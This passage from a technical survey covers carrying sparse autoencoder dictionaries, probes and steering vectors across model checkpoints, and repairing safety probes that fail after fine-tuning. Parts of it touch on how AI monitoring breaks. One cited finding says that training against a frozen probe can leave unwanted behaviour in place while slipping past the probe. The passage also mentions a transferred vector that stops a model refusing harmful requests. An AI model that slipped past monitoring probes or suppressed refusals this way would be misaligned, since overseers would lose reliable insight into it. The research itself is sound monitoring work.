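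Even a perfect reconstruction leaves the individual features open, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows for the simplest case. Let a linear dictionary have perpendicular directions as the rows of D, so that the code is f = yD' and the reconstruction is fD. For any rotation Q of the code, replacing D with QD changes the code to fQ' and the reconstruction to

fQ'QD = fD,

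which is the same as before. With a 45-degree rotation, a signal that one feature carried alone, with code (1, 0), becomes (0.71, 0.71) and is split between two features. A sparse autoencoder has less freedom because it must use few features at a time, but it still has a lot. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained dictionaries on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. One common design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features, although another design recovered nearly all of them.

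### Do the same features respond to the same text?

For carrying labels, it matters more whether a feature responds to the same tokens in both models. To measure this, McCann applied one training run's dictionary to that run's activations and to another run's, then correlated each feature's strengths across the two.

| Measure | Dictionary unchanged | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, average correlation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
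| Pythia-70m, average correlation | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Pythia-70m, share of features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

This is McCann's best evidence that the rotation matches content between runs. A rotation that reproduced only the covariance would give the dictionary plausible vectors, but the features would be unlikely to respond to the same tokens.

The correlations are still too low to copy labels without checking them. If a feature's strengths in two runs have a correlation of 0.44, its strength in one run accounts for only 19% of the variance in the other. When Kutsyk and colleagues applied an unchanged Mistral dictionary to a mathematics fine-tune, the average correlation was 0.958. On Pythia, even at the best point in the stream, only about half the features had a correlation above 0.5.

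McCann attributes the shortfall to a part of the map that isn't a rotation, mostly near the output, where the correlations were lowest. Small mismatches could also push features across their thresholds, and the runs may have learned some different things. The correlations alone can't separate these causes.

### Decoder directions that match too well

McCann also trained a separate dictionary on each Pythia run and compared the dictionaries' decoder directions without any rotation. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart in the other run's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann interprets this as the decoder directions matching across runs while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

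This is hard to reconcile with random rotations. If the runs' activations differ by a random rotation and the dictionaries learn their directions from the activations, the decoders should differ by that rotation too. Among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of about 0.16, and a cosine of 0.5 is practically impossible by chance.

Dictionaries trained on the same model usually agree much less than McCann's did across models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), two dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B from different random initializations shared only 30% of their features. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), a single direction in one dictionary could replace a decoder direction in the other in only 20% of cases.

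The most likely explanation is that McCann's dictionaries all started from the same random directions and hardly moved. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found this problem in a type of sparse autoencoder with a reputation for stability. Its dictionaries agreed across training runs because they had started out identical. With different starts, they converged more slowly than ordinary dictionaries.

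Decoder directions can also stay near their starting values while reconstruction improves. In one training run on 500 million tokens, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that most directions had barely changed after 5% of training (25 million tokens), when EV was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. McCann's Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 65,536 different tokens, though training may have gone over them many times.

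McCann's paper doesn't state how the dictionaries were initialised or explain why the cosines and the rotations conflict. Retraining the dictionaries from different starts would directly test whether initialisation explains the conflict.

A large mean in the activations can also inflate cosines, but it doesn't seem to explain high cosines between two runs. Activations often have such a mean, and directions learned from uncentred data can all lean towards it. In Pythia-160m, Brzozowski and Chung found that the centres of activation clusters had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another before centring and about zero afterwards. But a random rotation between runs would turn the mean as well, so the directions in the two runs would lean towards unrelated means.

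McCann computed the fitted rotations from activations alone, so they would be unaffected if the dictionaries kept their random starting directions. But the features carried between runs would then be mostly arbitrary directions, and the experiment would provide little evidence about labelled features learned by a fully trained dictionary.

### From step 3,000 to step 143,000

McCann reports one Pythia result for successive checkpoints, from layer 3 of a single run. The dictionary had an EV of 0.907 on the checkpoint it was trained on. On the other checkpoint, its EV was −0.86 without rotation and 0.73 after rotation.

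The rotation recovered less here than between separate runs, where the EV was at least 0.85, even though two checkpoints of one run share more of their coordinates. At step 3,000, the model has completed only about 2% of its training and presumably computes much less than the finished model. Two finished runs may have learned more similar things than an early and a final checkpoint of the same run. For someone updating a dictionary, how much the model has learned since the last version may matter more than how far its coordinates have rotated.

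The fitted rotation was 16.81 from the identity, which corresponds to a trace of about 371 and to the average cosine of 0.72 mentioned earlier. The true drift could be smaller, because any directions the text didn't determine will have added to the distance.

McCann correctly describes 16.81 as about half the distance of 32.00 for separate runs, but wrongly equates this with about 50% of the volume of all rotations. Distance and volume are very different in high dimensions. The trace of a random rotation has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so almost all random rotations lie within 0.1 of the distance 32.00. A distance of 16.81 corresponds to a trace of 371, which is 371 standard deviations above the average, so the share of rotations this close to the identity is practically zero. The later checkpoint has therefore kept far more of its early coordinate system than the 50% figure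 suggests.

In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the paper, McCann calls the checkpoint result the most dubious part of the work because it covers one layer, one run and one pair of checkpoints. McCann also doesn't report firing correlations for this pair, so it is unknown how many features responded to the same text.

*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) covers more models, but its learned alignments don't test a single rotation. It carried concept directions from earlier checkpoints to later ones in seven models and measured how far the model's predictions changed. Directions from the earliest checkpoint did worse than the later checkpoint's own in all seven models when they were found with principal or independent components. They did better in five of the seven when found with non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds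 activations by adding parts together.

### Steering without the rotation

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann computed such vectors in one training run by taking the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text, then added them unchanged to the activations of models from other runs.

In the toy models with shared input and output weights, the results varied by vector. A vector for nesting depth had almost the same effect in the other runs, presumably because the shared output weights fix the output direction for depth. A vector that suppresses the signal for invalid strings needed about four times the strength in the other runs. A third vector, for closing brackets, had no effect in its own model at low strength but lowered accuracy by 0.183 in the others.

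McCann then tried three vectors on Pythia, for positive sentiment, names and large numbers. All three changed the other runs' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original run's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and writes in the post that such vectors steer the other model in the opposite direction, but the measurements don't show that. McCann measured the change on Pythia with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and shows only how much the predictions changed. A random rotation would also not reverse a vector. In 512 dimensions, it would leave the vector nearly at right angles to its original direction, typically with a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. The unrotated vector would therefore be close to an arbitrary one in the other model, and could easily disrupt that model without steering it either way.

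The obvious remedy is to rotate the steering vector before using it in the other model. McCann recommends this but hasn't tested it, and the post lists it among the predictions that could prove the hypothesis wrong. A good test would measure whether the rotated sentiment vector makes the other model's text more positive, since a smaller divergence could just mean that the vector has less effect.

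### Larger models

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on larger models. McCann notes that doing so would take little compute, since it needs only one Procrustes fit per pair of models, and the whole original study ran in about nine hours on a consumer graphics card. McCann also says that a pair of models with more than 10 billion parameters would refute the hypothesis if rotation didn't improve the EV.

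In the closest evidence from larger models, Sweeney found a poor fit between two generations of Qwen. This shows that one rotation doesn't always relate two models from the same developer. It isn't a failed replication, because the two generations differ in more than their random starts.

A replication would be more informative if it used fully trained dictionaries with different starting values, fitted the rotation on separate text, and included controls for the means and for matched noise. For a fine-tuned successor, the unchanged dictionary is usually a much stronger baseline than it was in McCann's tests. Fine-tuning may also make changes that aren't rotations, which a map restricted to rotations can't undo.

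## Repairing outdated probes with unlabelled activations

Probes trained on a model can become unreliable after the model is fine-tuned. In June 2026, Duan measured how often this happens after routine updates and tested whether developers can repair the probes without labelling new data.

### How often frozen probes fail

Duan trained probes on two open instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and one with about 2 billion parameters, then tested the unchanged probes on updated versions of those models. Duan used two general kinds of update. Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training small matrices that are added to its frozen weights. A developer can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the weights. QLoRA does the same training on a model already quantized to 4 bits.

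The benchmark had 2,520 cells, each pairing one probe at one layer with one update. Duan counted a cell as having a big drop if the probe's AUC fell by more than a set cutoff.

| Probe | What it detects | Share of cells with a big drop |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Concrete personal details in otherwise matched text | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | Harmful content | 35.9% |
| High stakes | High-stakes situations, in synthetic text | 21.0% |
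| Refusal | Refusal as opposed to compliance | 7.9% |

Nearly all the damage came from fine-tuning. Excluding the synthetic high-stakes probe, 2.5% of cells had a big drop after quantization, compared with 47.6% after LoRA and 58.9% after QLoRA. Fine-tuning also made about one cell in seven unusable, while quantization made none of its 840 cells unusable. With the cutoff for a big drop set anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantized cells had one, compared with more than 35% of cells after every LoRA-type update.

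Merging the LoRA matrices into the weights did not change the rate, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the developer serves the model. The 4-bit quantization that QLoRA uses was nearly harmless by itself. Duan suggests that probes survive it because quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to preserve the model's outputs, which also roughly preserves the activations in between.

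We can't tell from an update's purpose which probe will fail. Some of Duan's LoRA updates trained the models' refusal behaviour directly, yet the refusal probe was the most stable of the four. But the two fine-tuning conditions, out of seven, that trained the models on text with personal details did the most harm to the privacy probe. Duan also suggests that a narrow property like privacy may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning can displace more easily.

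Duan used labels to train new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, to test whether an update had removed a property or only changed its direction. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost performance, so in most of these cells the updated model still represented the property in a form that a linear probe could read.

### The repair and its controls

Training a new probe requires labelled examples. Duan's repair avoids this by translating the updated model's activations back into the form the old probe expects:

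1. Run the same unlabelled text through the original and the updated model, and record the activations at each layer that has a probe.
2. For each layer, fit a map that takes the updated model's activations as close as possible to the original model's activations for the same text.
3. When the updated model is in use, send its activations through the map.
4. Apply the old probe to the result.

Duan ordered realignment and three other repairs from least to most effort. Realignment comes first because it needs no labels. It is followed by recalibrating the probe's scores, training a small new classifier on a few labelled examples, and fully retraining the probe with labels. A developer moves on to the next repair only if the earlier ones fail.

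In a test with 216 cells, realignment repaired every stale cell that needed repair, which left none for the other three methods to fix. Recalibration alone could not have restored the AUC, because it does not change the order of the scores.

Two controls tested whether the repair depends on matching the two models or whether any transformation of the activations would work. One replaced the fitted map with a random orthogonal matrix. In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream, such a matrix would point the probe in a random direction, so we would expect its ranking to be near chance. The other control fitted the map to shuffled pairs, which left the probes worse than with no repair.

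### Why unlabelled text is enough

The algebra shows where the information comes from if the map may stretch and shear as well as rotate. Let X hold the updated model's centred activations and Y the original model's, with matching rows. An affine fit minimises ‖XM − Y‖² over all matrices M, whereas the Procrustes fit allows only orthogonal ones. With enough varied pairs, the solution is

M = (X'X)⁻¹X'Y.

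The rules for carrying a probe are the same as for a rotation, with M in place of Q. The new weights are Mw, and the new offset is b + (μY − μXM)w. Substituting the solution for M gives

Mw = (X'X)⁻¹X'(Yw).

Apart from a constant, Yw contains the old probe's scores on the original model. The right-hand side is the formula for an ordinary linear regression that predicts those scores from the updated model's activations. An affine repair of one probe is therefore the same as training a new probe to predict the old probe's scores, which requires no human labels.

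The regression works only if some of the unlabelled text contains the property the probe detects. To repair a privacy probe, for example, a developer needs some text with personal details and some without, though no one has to label which is which. If none of the text contains personal details, the old scores will hardly vary, and the regression will mostly fit irrelevant differences.

The repaired probe will also inherit the old one's mistakes. If the old probe flagged harmless requests that sound dangerous, the regression will learn to flag them too.

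An affine repair can succeed even if the two models' activations match poorly overall, because it only has to predict one number. A Procrustes fit has to match every direction and may align low-variance directions poorly.

Like the Procrustes fit, the affine fit has a unique solution only if there are more pairs than activation dimensions. A developer can use fewer pairs by penalising large weights in the regression, as is commonly done when training probes.

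Decoders in brain-computer interfaces become outdated in a similar way, losing accuracy at reading behaviour from neural recordings as the recordings change over time. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* compares three ways of realigning recordings from monkeys without recalibrating the decoder. Two use adversarial networks to match the overall distributions of signals, and the third is a Procrustes method. Researchers can't return a brain to its earlier state to record its response to a new stimulus, but a developer who has kept the old weights can run both checkpoints on the same new input and collect paired activations at any time.

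### A shift and a stretch that rotation can't undo

Suppose a base model has two-dimensional activations and a probe that adds the two coordinates, with weights w = (1, 1) and offset 0. Fine-tuning triples the second coordinate and then adds 4 to the first. The table shows the old probe's scores under three kinds of repair.

| Class | Base activation | Successor activation | Score on the base | Rotation only | Rotation and corrected means | Affine map |
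|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | (2, −1) | (6, −3) | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| positive | (1, 2) | (5, 6) | 3 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| negative | (−2, 1) | (2, 3) | −1 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| negative | (−1, −2) | (3, −6) | −3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

The rotation is computed from X'Y, which for the centred activations is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 30. Both entries are positive, so the best rotation is the identity, which changes nothing. If the successor's activations had been rotated as well as stretched, the fit would have undone the rotation but left the stretch.

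With the rotation alone, the probe flags three of the four inputs, including a negative one. Correcting the means removes the shift. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), which carries classifiers between neural networks, includes this correction in its definition of the alignment and never uses the rotated weights alone. Here the correction changes which inputs the probe flags, but not the order of the scores. One positive example still scores below one negative example, so the AUC is 0.75 with or without the correction.

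The affine fit gives M as a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1/3. With new weights Mw = (1, 1/3) and a new offset of −4, the probe gives all four inputs their original scores. For example, the first input's score is 6 × 1 − 3 × 1/3 − 4 = 1.

The successor's activations still distinguish the classes, since a probe that read only their first coordinate would separate all four examples. The Procrustes fit doesn't find this probe because it matches the activations as a whole, without any information about the classes or the old scores.

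We can separate the rotation in any such map from the rest. If the singular value decomposition of M is USV', then

M = (UV')(VSV').

The first factor is a rotation, and the second stretches or shrinks the result along perpendicular axes by the singular values. If every singular value is 1, the second factor is the identity and a rotation is enough. In the example, the first factor is the identity and the second is M itself, so none of the remaining difference is a rotation. The rotation factor can differ from the Procrustes fit, because the fit also depends on how much the activations vary in each direction.

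### How much of the drift is rotation?

Restoring a probe's AUC with a fitted map doesn't by itself show whether a rotation would have been enough. Testing that requires fitting several classes of map to the same pair of models. Dingeto (2026) did this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using small transformers with 8 layers and 256 dimensions.

Dingeto trained the models on synthetic stories made by filling slots in a template with names, places and objects from fixed lists, so the correct answer for each slot was always known. The probes had to read these details from the activation at one position in the story. Probes fitted to the earlier model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three training runs tested. Probes also failed in all six pairings of models trained from different random starts.

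Dingeto then fitted an affine map for each of the nine cases (the three later checkpoints and the six pairings), using about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations. The maps restored the probes' original performance in every case. The activations have 256 dimensions, so this is about 27 pairs per dimension. Qwen2.5-7B would require about 98,000 pairs for the same ratio.

For three of the nine cases, Dingeto also compared maps with different amounts of freedom:

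| Kind of map | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 or 4 | almost none |
| Rotation only | about half |
| Non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64 | nearly all |
| Full affine map | all |

The rank of a change is the number of independent directions it affects. A change with a rank between 16 and 64 therefore affects from one sixteenth to one quarter of these models' 256 dimensions.

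Only one of the three cases is a later checkpoint of the same run, while the other two compare models from different random starts. The finding that rotation recovers about half the drift therefore comes from one small model, which is not enough to estimate the share for a fine-tuned language model. It does show that a probe can fail completely on a later checkpoint when a rotation could repair only part of the damage.

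The range of ranks may also depend on how many directions the probes use. A linear classifier needs at most 19 directions to tell 20 names apart, and at most 11 each for 12 places and 12 objects. If the probes cover all three slots, the map has to place up to 41 directions correctly, which is within Dingeto's range. A probe for a single yes-or-no property needs only one direction, so a simpler change might repair it.

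With McCann's rotations between separate Pythia runs, dictionaries explained at least 85% of the variance. This figure is not comparable to a measure of probe performance, because explained variance depends mostly on the largest directions in the activations, whereas a probe may depend on a small one.

### When the information is gone

Applying an affine map and then a linear probe to the updated model's activations is equivalent to applying a different linear probe to them directly. Realignment therefore can't do better than the best linear probe trained on the updated model. If that probe fails too, the property can no longer be read linearly from the updated model's activations, and no linear repair will work.

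Dingeto produced this kind of failure by training a model to make its activations resemble reconstructions of them from text descriptions. The model still predicted text as well as before, but newly trained probes could no longer recover some of the details that earlier probes had.

Ordinary training can have a similar effect on information that a model was specially trained to keep readable. Dingeto continued training Pythia-160M with an additional loss that made 64 chosen words easy for a linear probe to detect, and then trained it further without that loss. New probes fitted at each checkpoint gave these AUCs:

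| Further training steps | Specially trained model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| 250 | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.77 to 0.79 |

Dingeto fitted new probes each time, so outdated probes can't explain the decline. Applying the additional loss at every tenth step kept the AUC at 0.85 to 0.90. A property a model learned because it helps predict text may last longer than one it learned only to satisfy an additional loss. Duan's 42 retrained probes suggest that the safety properties in that study mostly lasted.

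Before relying on a repair for an important probe, a developer could therefore train a new probe on labelled activations from the updated model. If the new probe works and the old one doesn't, a map can probably help. This check takes as much work as the retraining that realignment is meant to avoid, so it makes more sense for a few probes than as a routine step for all of them.

### Probes that read angles instead of coordinates

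A developer can also build a probe that depends less on a model's coordinates in the first place. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. For two activations u and v, the angle is

arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles, whatever the width of the model. In the version that Bakker and Louizos recommend, u and v contain the joined activations from every layer, so nobody has to choose a layer.

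After an update, the developer runs the anchors through the new model once and measures new angles, without labels or a fitted map. Unlike Duan's repair, this method doesn't need the old weights. But the developer must have trained the probe on angles from the beginning, so the method can't repair an existing probe that reads coordinates.

A rotation leaves every angle unchanged, but a shift or an uneven stretch can change them. In the worked example, the two positive activations are at right angles in the base model and about 77 degrees apart in the successor. This approach is therefore exact only for the part of the drift that a rotation could undo, and any further benefit depends on the probe still working when the angles change slightly.

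Bakker and Louizos tested the approach in a setup modelled on Duan's. They trained probes on XSTest prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned the models on refusal data with LoRA and QLoRA. The probes that used angles across all layers held up better than ordinary probes, both after these updates and after quantization. They also held up better than probes that used angles at a single layer. Duan's most stable probe came from XSTest, so it remains unclear whether the method would protect the more fragile privacy probe.

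### Why other studies found that probes survive

Tsatsos applied base-model probes for harmful requests to eight successors and found almost no loss of AUC. This is compatible with Duan's results, because the two studies tested different updates, concepts, layers and token positions.

The concept being probed probably matters most. Tsatsos used XSTest, the same source as Duan's refusal probe, which had a big drop in about 50 of 630 cells. Even if all 50 were among the 420 fine-tuning cells, the rate would be only about 12%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no big drop in eight independent successors would be more than a third. At the privacy probe's rate, that result would be very unlikely.

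The kind of update also affects whether a probe survives, but the size of the update is a poor predictor. The probes in Tsatsos survived distillation, while the small adapters in Duan often broke probes. Duan's explanation, also given earlier for the surviving probes, is that only movement along a probe's direction affects its scores.

The fine-tuning method also affects how far activations move. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared several methods on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, including ordinary fine-tuning and one that discourages rotation of the most important directions in the weights. The latter kept the model's average activations closest to the original's. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training against a frozen probe can move activations across the probe's boundary while the unwanted behaviour remains, so a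 developer should recheck the old probe's readings after such training.

A probe can look stable or fragile depending on the layer and token position it reads. Tsatsos chose a layer where the classes were easy to separate and averaged the activations over the prompt's last eight tokens. Duan tested several depths, including some that a developer might not choose, and read only the prompt's final token. Laubrock's probes also lost much more accuracy at the last position than on the text itself. In Duan's check on 12 cells, AUC fell by 0.082 when probes read the model's response, compared with 0.030 when they read the prompt.

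Chopra's fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B changed deeper layers more, and the amount of training also mattered. When the model was trained on language inference, the cosine between old and new activations at layer 22 was 0.971 after 400 examples and fell only slightly, to 0.960, after 2,000. But the cosine between old and new dictionary codes fell from 0.740 to 0.557 over the same period.

Dingeto's probes failed after 1,500 steps, but that was a lot of training for such small models. In the same synthetic setting, the runs that used the additional loss lasted 3,000 steps in total. A short fine-tune of a large pretrained model is a much smaller intervention, and we can't infer from Dingeto's result how many steps it would take for a probe to fail.

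Developers may be able to predict which probes need checking first. Duan trained a model to predict each probe's change in AUC from information available before any test on the updated model, such as the kind of update and measurements of the activations' geometry. For a family of updates that the predictor had not seen, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of past averages. For a model it had not seen, the predictor did only slightly better than the table, at 0.67 compared with 0.64, and the study included only two models. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to test first after a fine-tune, not to replace testing.

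## Affine maps and a labelled reference space

Affine maps can repair single probes. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether such maps can also transfer whole dictionaries between models. They call the map a stitch because it can join one model's early layers to another's later ones.

### Two maps between models of different widths

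Chen and colleagues worked with pairs of models from the same family but of different sizes. Let y be an activation of the smaller model, which already has a dictionary, and x the larger model's activation for the same token. The two maps are

down: x → xM + m, and up: y → yN + n.

The larger model is wider, so M and N aren't square and neither can be a full rotation. Training minimises the sum of four squared errors: one for each map, one for mapping from the larger model to the smaller and back, and one for mapping from the smaller model to the larger and back.

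The round-trip terms counteract the shrinkage in least-squares predictions by pushing the two maps towards being inverses. Suppose a coordinate has a variance of 1 in both models and the two versions have a correlation of r. The least-squares prediction of either version is the other multiplied by r, so mapping a value down and back up multiplies it by r². At r = 0.8, this leaves 64% of the original value.

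Chen and colleagues trained the maps on 180,000 passages of web text, leaving out special tokens. For each layer of the smaller model, they chose the layer of the larger model whose activations were most closely related to its own. The rules for converting the dictionary are the same as for a rotation, with M in place of Q and N in place of Q'.

| Models | EV, original dictionary on smaller model | EV, transferred dictionary on larger model | Loss added on smaller model | Loss added on larger model |
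|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to 160m | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The transferred dictionaries are much better than random ones but too poor to use without further training, partly because the two models differ in width. Every transferred feature passes through the smaller model's space, so the Pythia dictionary can read and write at most 512 of the larger model's 768 dimensions. A fine-tuned successor would not have this problem because it is as wide as its parent.

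The smaller model may also lack some of what the larger one represents. When Chen and colleagues connected GPT-2 small's early layers to GPT-2 medium's later ones, the combined model had a loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). For Pythia and Gemma, the small-to-large combination was worse than either model alone.

### A cheaper start for a new dictionary

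A transferred dictionary can still be a good starting point for training. On Pythia-160m, dictionaries initialized from the transferred one reached an explained variance of about 90% with 30% to 50% less computation than dictionaries initialized from random weights. This comparison includes the computation for training the maps, which is about 1% of that for a full dictionary run. For small dictionaries, training the maps takes more computation than it saves.

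The saving depends on already having the smaller model's dictionary. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations on Pythia-70m and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ on Pythia-160m, so training the first dictionary only to speed up the second would use more computation than it saves. The estimates also leave out the computation needed to collect the activations.

Decoder directions moved less during training from the transferred initialization than from a random one, so the old labels are more likely to remain correct. That likelihood depends on the feature. Chen and colleagues called a feature structural if it stayed active when a language model rewrote a sentence with different content but the same structure, and semantic otherwise. To measure transfer, they correlated each feature's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction between the two models. Structural features transferred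 fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly.

### Probes for code, and steering into Greek

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight yes-or-no classification datasets. Ordinary probes trained on Pythia-70m worked about as well on Pythia-160m's mapped activations as probes trained on Pythia-160m itself. Without retraining, probes that read only 1 to 50 dictionary features also beat probes that read random features on most datasets, but they transferred poorly on the datasets about code and language. Retraining them on the same transferred features fixed this, so the features still carried the information, but the old probes no longer weighted them correctly.

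The maps were trained on English web text, which contains little code or text in other languages, and this may be part of the explanation. The steering results are consistent with this explanation. Chen and colleagues computed a steering vector for each of 20 languages in Gemma 2 2B, mapped it to Gemma 2 9B, and counted how often the larger model answered English prompts in the target language.

| Target language | Gemma 2 9B's own vector | Vector from Gemma 2 2B |
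|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Vectors transferred better for languages that were more common in the web text. In French, the transferred vector did far better than the model's own, presumably because the model's own vector or its strength was badly chosen. The usual comparison with the model's own vector therefore isn't always a demanding test.

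Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well between the chat versions. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because those vectors come from the end of a chat prompt, next to special markers that were not in the maps' training data. As with rotations fitted on seven kinds of picture, a map can work well on the data it was fitted to but poorly on other data.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, had more success with a safety-related behaviour. They trained affine maps between the same two sizes of Gemma 2, using general text with and without chat conversations. In both directions, a transferred vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests had about the same effect as one computed in the receiving model. The test used only 15 responses at each strength.

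### Atlas-Alignment: one labelled space for many models

Chen and colleagues' method requires a new pair of maps for every pair of models. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, instead label one space thoroughly and align every new model to it. Their reference space, the Concept Atlas, consists of the feature strengths from an existing dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. It has about 16,000 axes, one for each feature, and a language model wrote the labels. They also tested a version with 65,000 axes.

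The atlas serves as a common space, like the one in hyperalignment, but differs in two ways. Hyperalignment averages all the subjects, while the atlas comes from one model and never changes. Adding a new model therefore doesn't affect earlier alignments, but each alignment inherits the gaps and labelling errors of Gemma's dictionary. The atlas's axes are also already labelled, while those of hyperalignment's space are arbitrary, so a direction in that space gets a meaning only from further data.

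The method works as follows:

1. Run the same sentences through Gemma and the new model. For each sentence, record the highest value that each atlas feature and each coordinate of the new model reaches. This gives one pair per sentence, so the tokenisers don't have to match.
2. Fit a matrix T with one row for each coordinate of the new model and one column for each atlas feature.
3. To search for a concept such as chess, make a list with a 1 for each atlas feature about chess and a 0 for the rest. Score every coordinate of the new model by the cosine between its row of T and this list.
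4. To steer towards the concept, add the list of scores to the new model's activation and rescale the result to its original length.

Puri and colleagues fitted T on 500,000 sentences and tested it on 500,000 others. The new models were GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Ministral-8B, and the base, chat and R1-distilled versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared five ways of computing T. One uses the covariance between coordinates and atlas features, and another uses the correlation. A third, Semantic Lens, describes each coordinate by the average atlas code of the sentences that activate it most. The other two are linear regression and a Procrustes fit. Since T has more columns than rows, the Procrustes fit makes the rows perpendicular and of length 1, much as the shared response model does with its columns.

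| Method | AUC | Average precision | Retrieval | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.81–0.86 | 0.36–0.49 | 0.97 | 85 |
| Correlation | 0.77–0.82 | 0.16–0.24 | 0.25 | 48 |
| Covariance | 0.77–0.82 | 0.16–0.24 | 0.16 | 36 |
| Semantic Lens | 0.70–0.78 | 0.11–0.19 | 0.80 | 23 |
| Linear regression | 0.73–0.81 | 0.13–0.23 | 0.03 | 7 |
| Chance or random direction | 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.015 | 2 |

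The first two columns show how well a concept translated into the new model identifies the sentences that activate the original atlas feature. The ranges cover six models, including five layers of the chat version of Llama. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Even at the best average precision, 0.49, many sentences near the top don't activate the atlas feature, so a translated label is only approximate.

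The retrieval column comes from 454 neurons in one layer of the chat model, each with a known description. A language model wrote 20 sentences for each description, and the score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position at which the method placed the right neuron. Puri and colleagues kept only neurons that had reliable descriptions and responded more strongly than any other neuron to the sentences written for them, so the score of 0.97 applies to clear cases.

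For steering, a language model judged how often the chat model's continuations expressed one of ten concepts. The score is how much steering several layers at once increased that frequency, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. It uses the best steering strength for each concept and doesn't penalise incoherent text.

The results for Llama's three versions are encouraging for anyone who needs to interpret a successor model. At layer 19, average precision was 0.49 for the base and chat models and 0.47 for the distilled one. Each version had its own T, but fitting it required only unlabelled sentences.

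With 10,000 sentences, regression and Procrustes both scored 0.85 on retrieval. With 500,000, Procrustes rose to 0.97 and regression fell to 0.03. More data shouldn't make a well-behaved fit so much worse, so regression's poor results don't show that freer maps are worse in general. The cause may be that many atlas features are rare. Puri and colleagues' regression has no penalty on large weights, so a feature that is active in only a few sentences can get a large and almost arbitrary weight. A larger sample brings in more such features.

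### What each kind of map preserves

A 512-dimensional affine map has 512² weights and 512 offsets, or 262,656 free parameters. A rotation matrix Q also has 512² entries, but the condition Q'Q = I leaves only 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 free parameters.

| Property | Rotation | Affine map |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths and angles | Unchanged | Can change |
| Classes that a linear probe can separate | Still separable | Still separable if the map has an inverse |
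| Return map | The transpose | The inverse, or a second fit |
| A probe and a steering vector with the same direction | Still have the same direction | Can end up with different directions |
| Pairs needed for a unique fit | More than 512 | More than 512 |

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) rotates activations for other languages towards those for English. It points out that the stricter map, a rotation with a shift, has the advantage of losing no information, so any improvement must come from the change of coordinates and not from discarding a distracting part of the activation.

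The fourth row of the table matters to anyone using a transferred direction to control a model. In the earlier example, fine-tuning tripled the second coordinate, so the base model's probe weights (1, 1) became (1, 1/3) on the successor to undo the tripling. But a steering vector (1, 1) must become (1, 3) to match the larger scale. These two directions are 53 degrees apart. Adding (1, 3) to the successor's activation raises the new probe's score by 2, just as adding (1, 1) did on the base model, while adding (1, 1/3) raises it by only 1.11.

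A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so an affine map's offset cancels and only the matrix should apply. Chen and colleagues leave the offset out, but Bello and colleagues include it in their formula, so even a steering vector of zero would change the larger model's activations.

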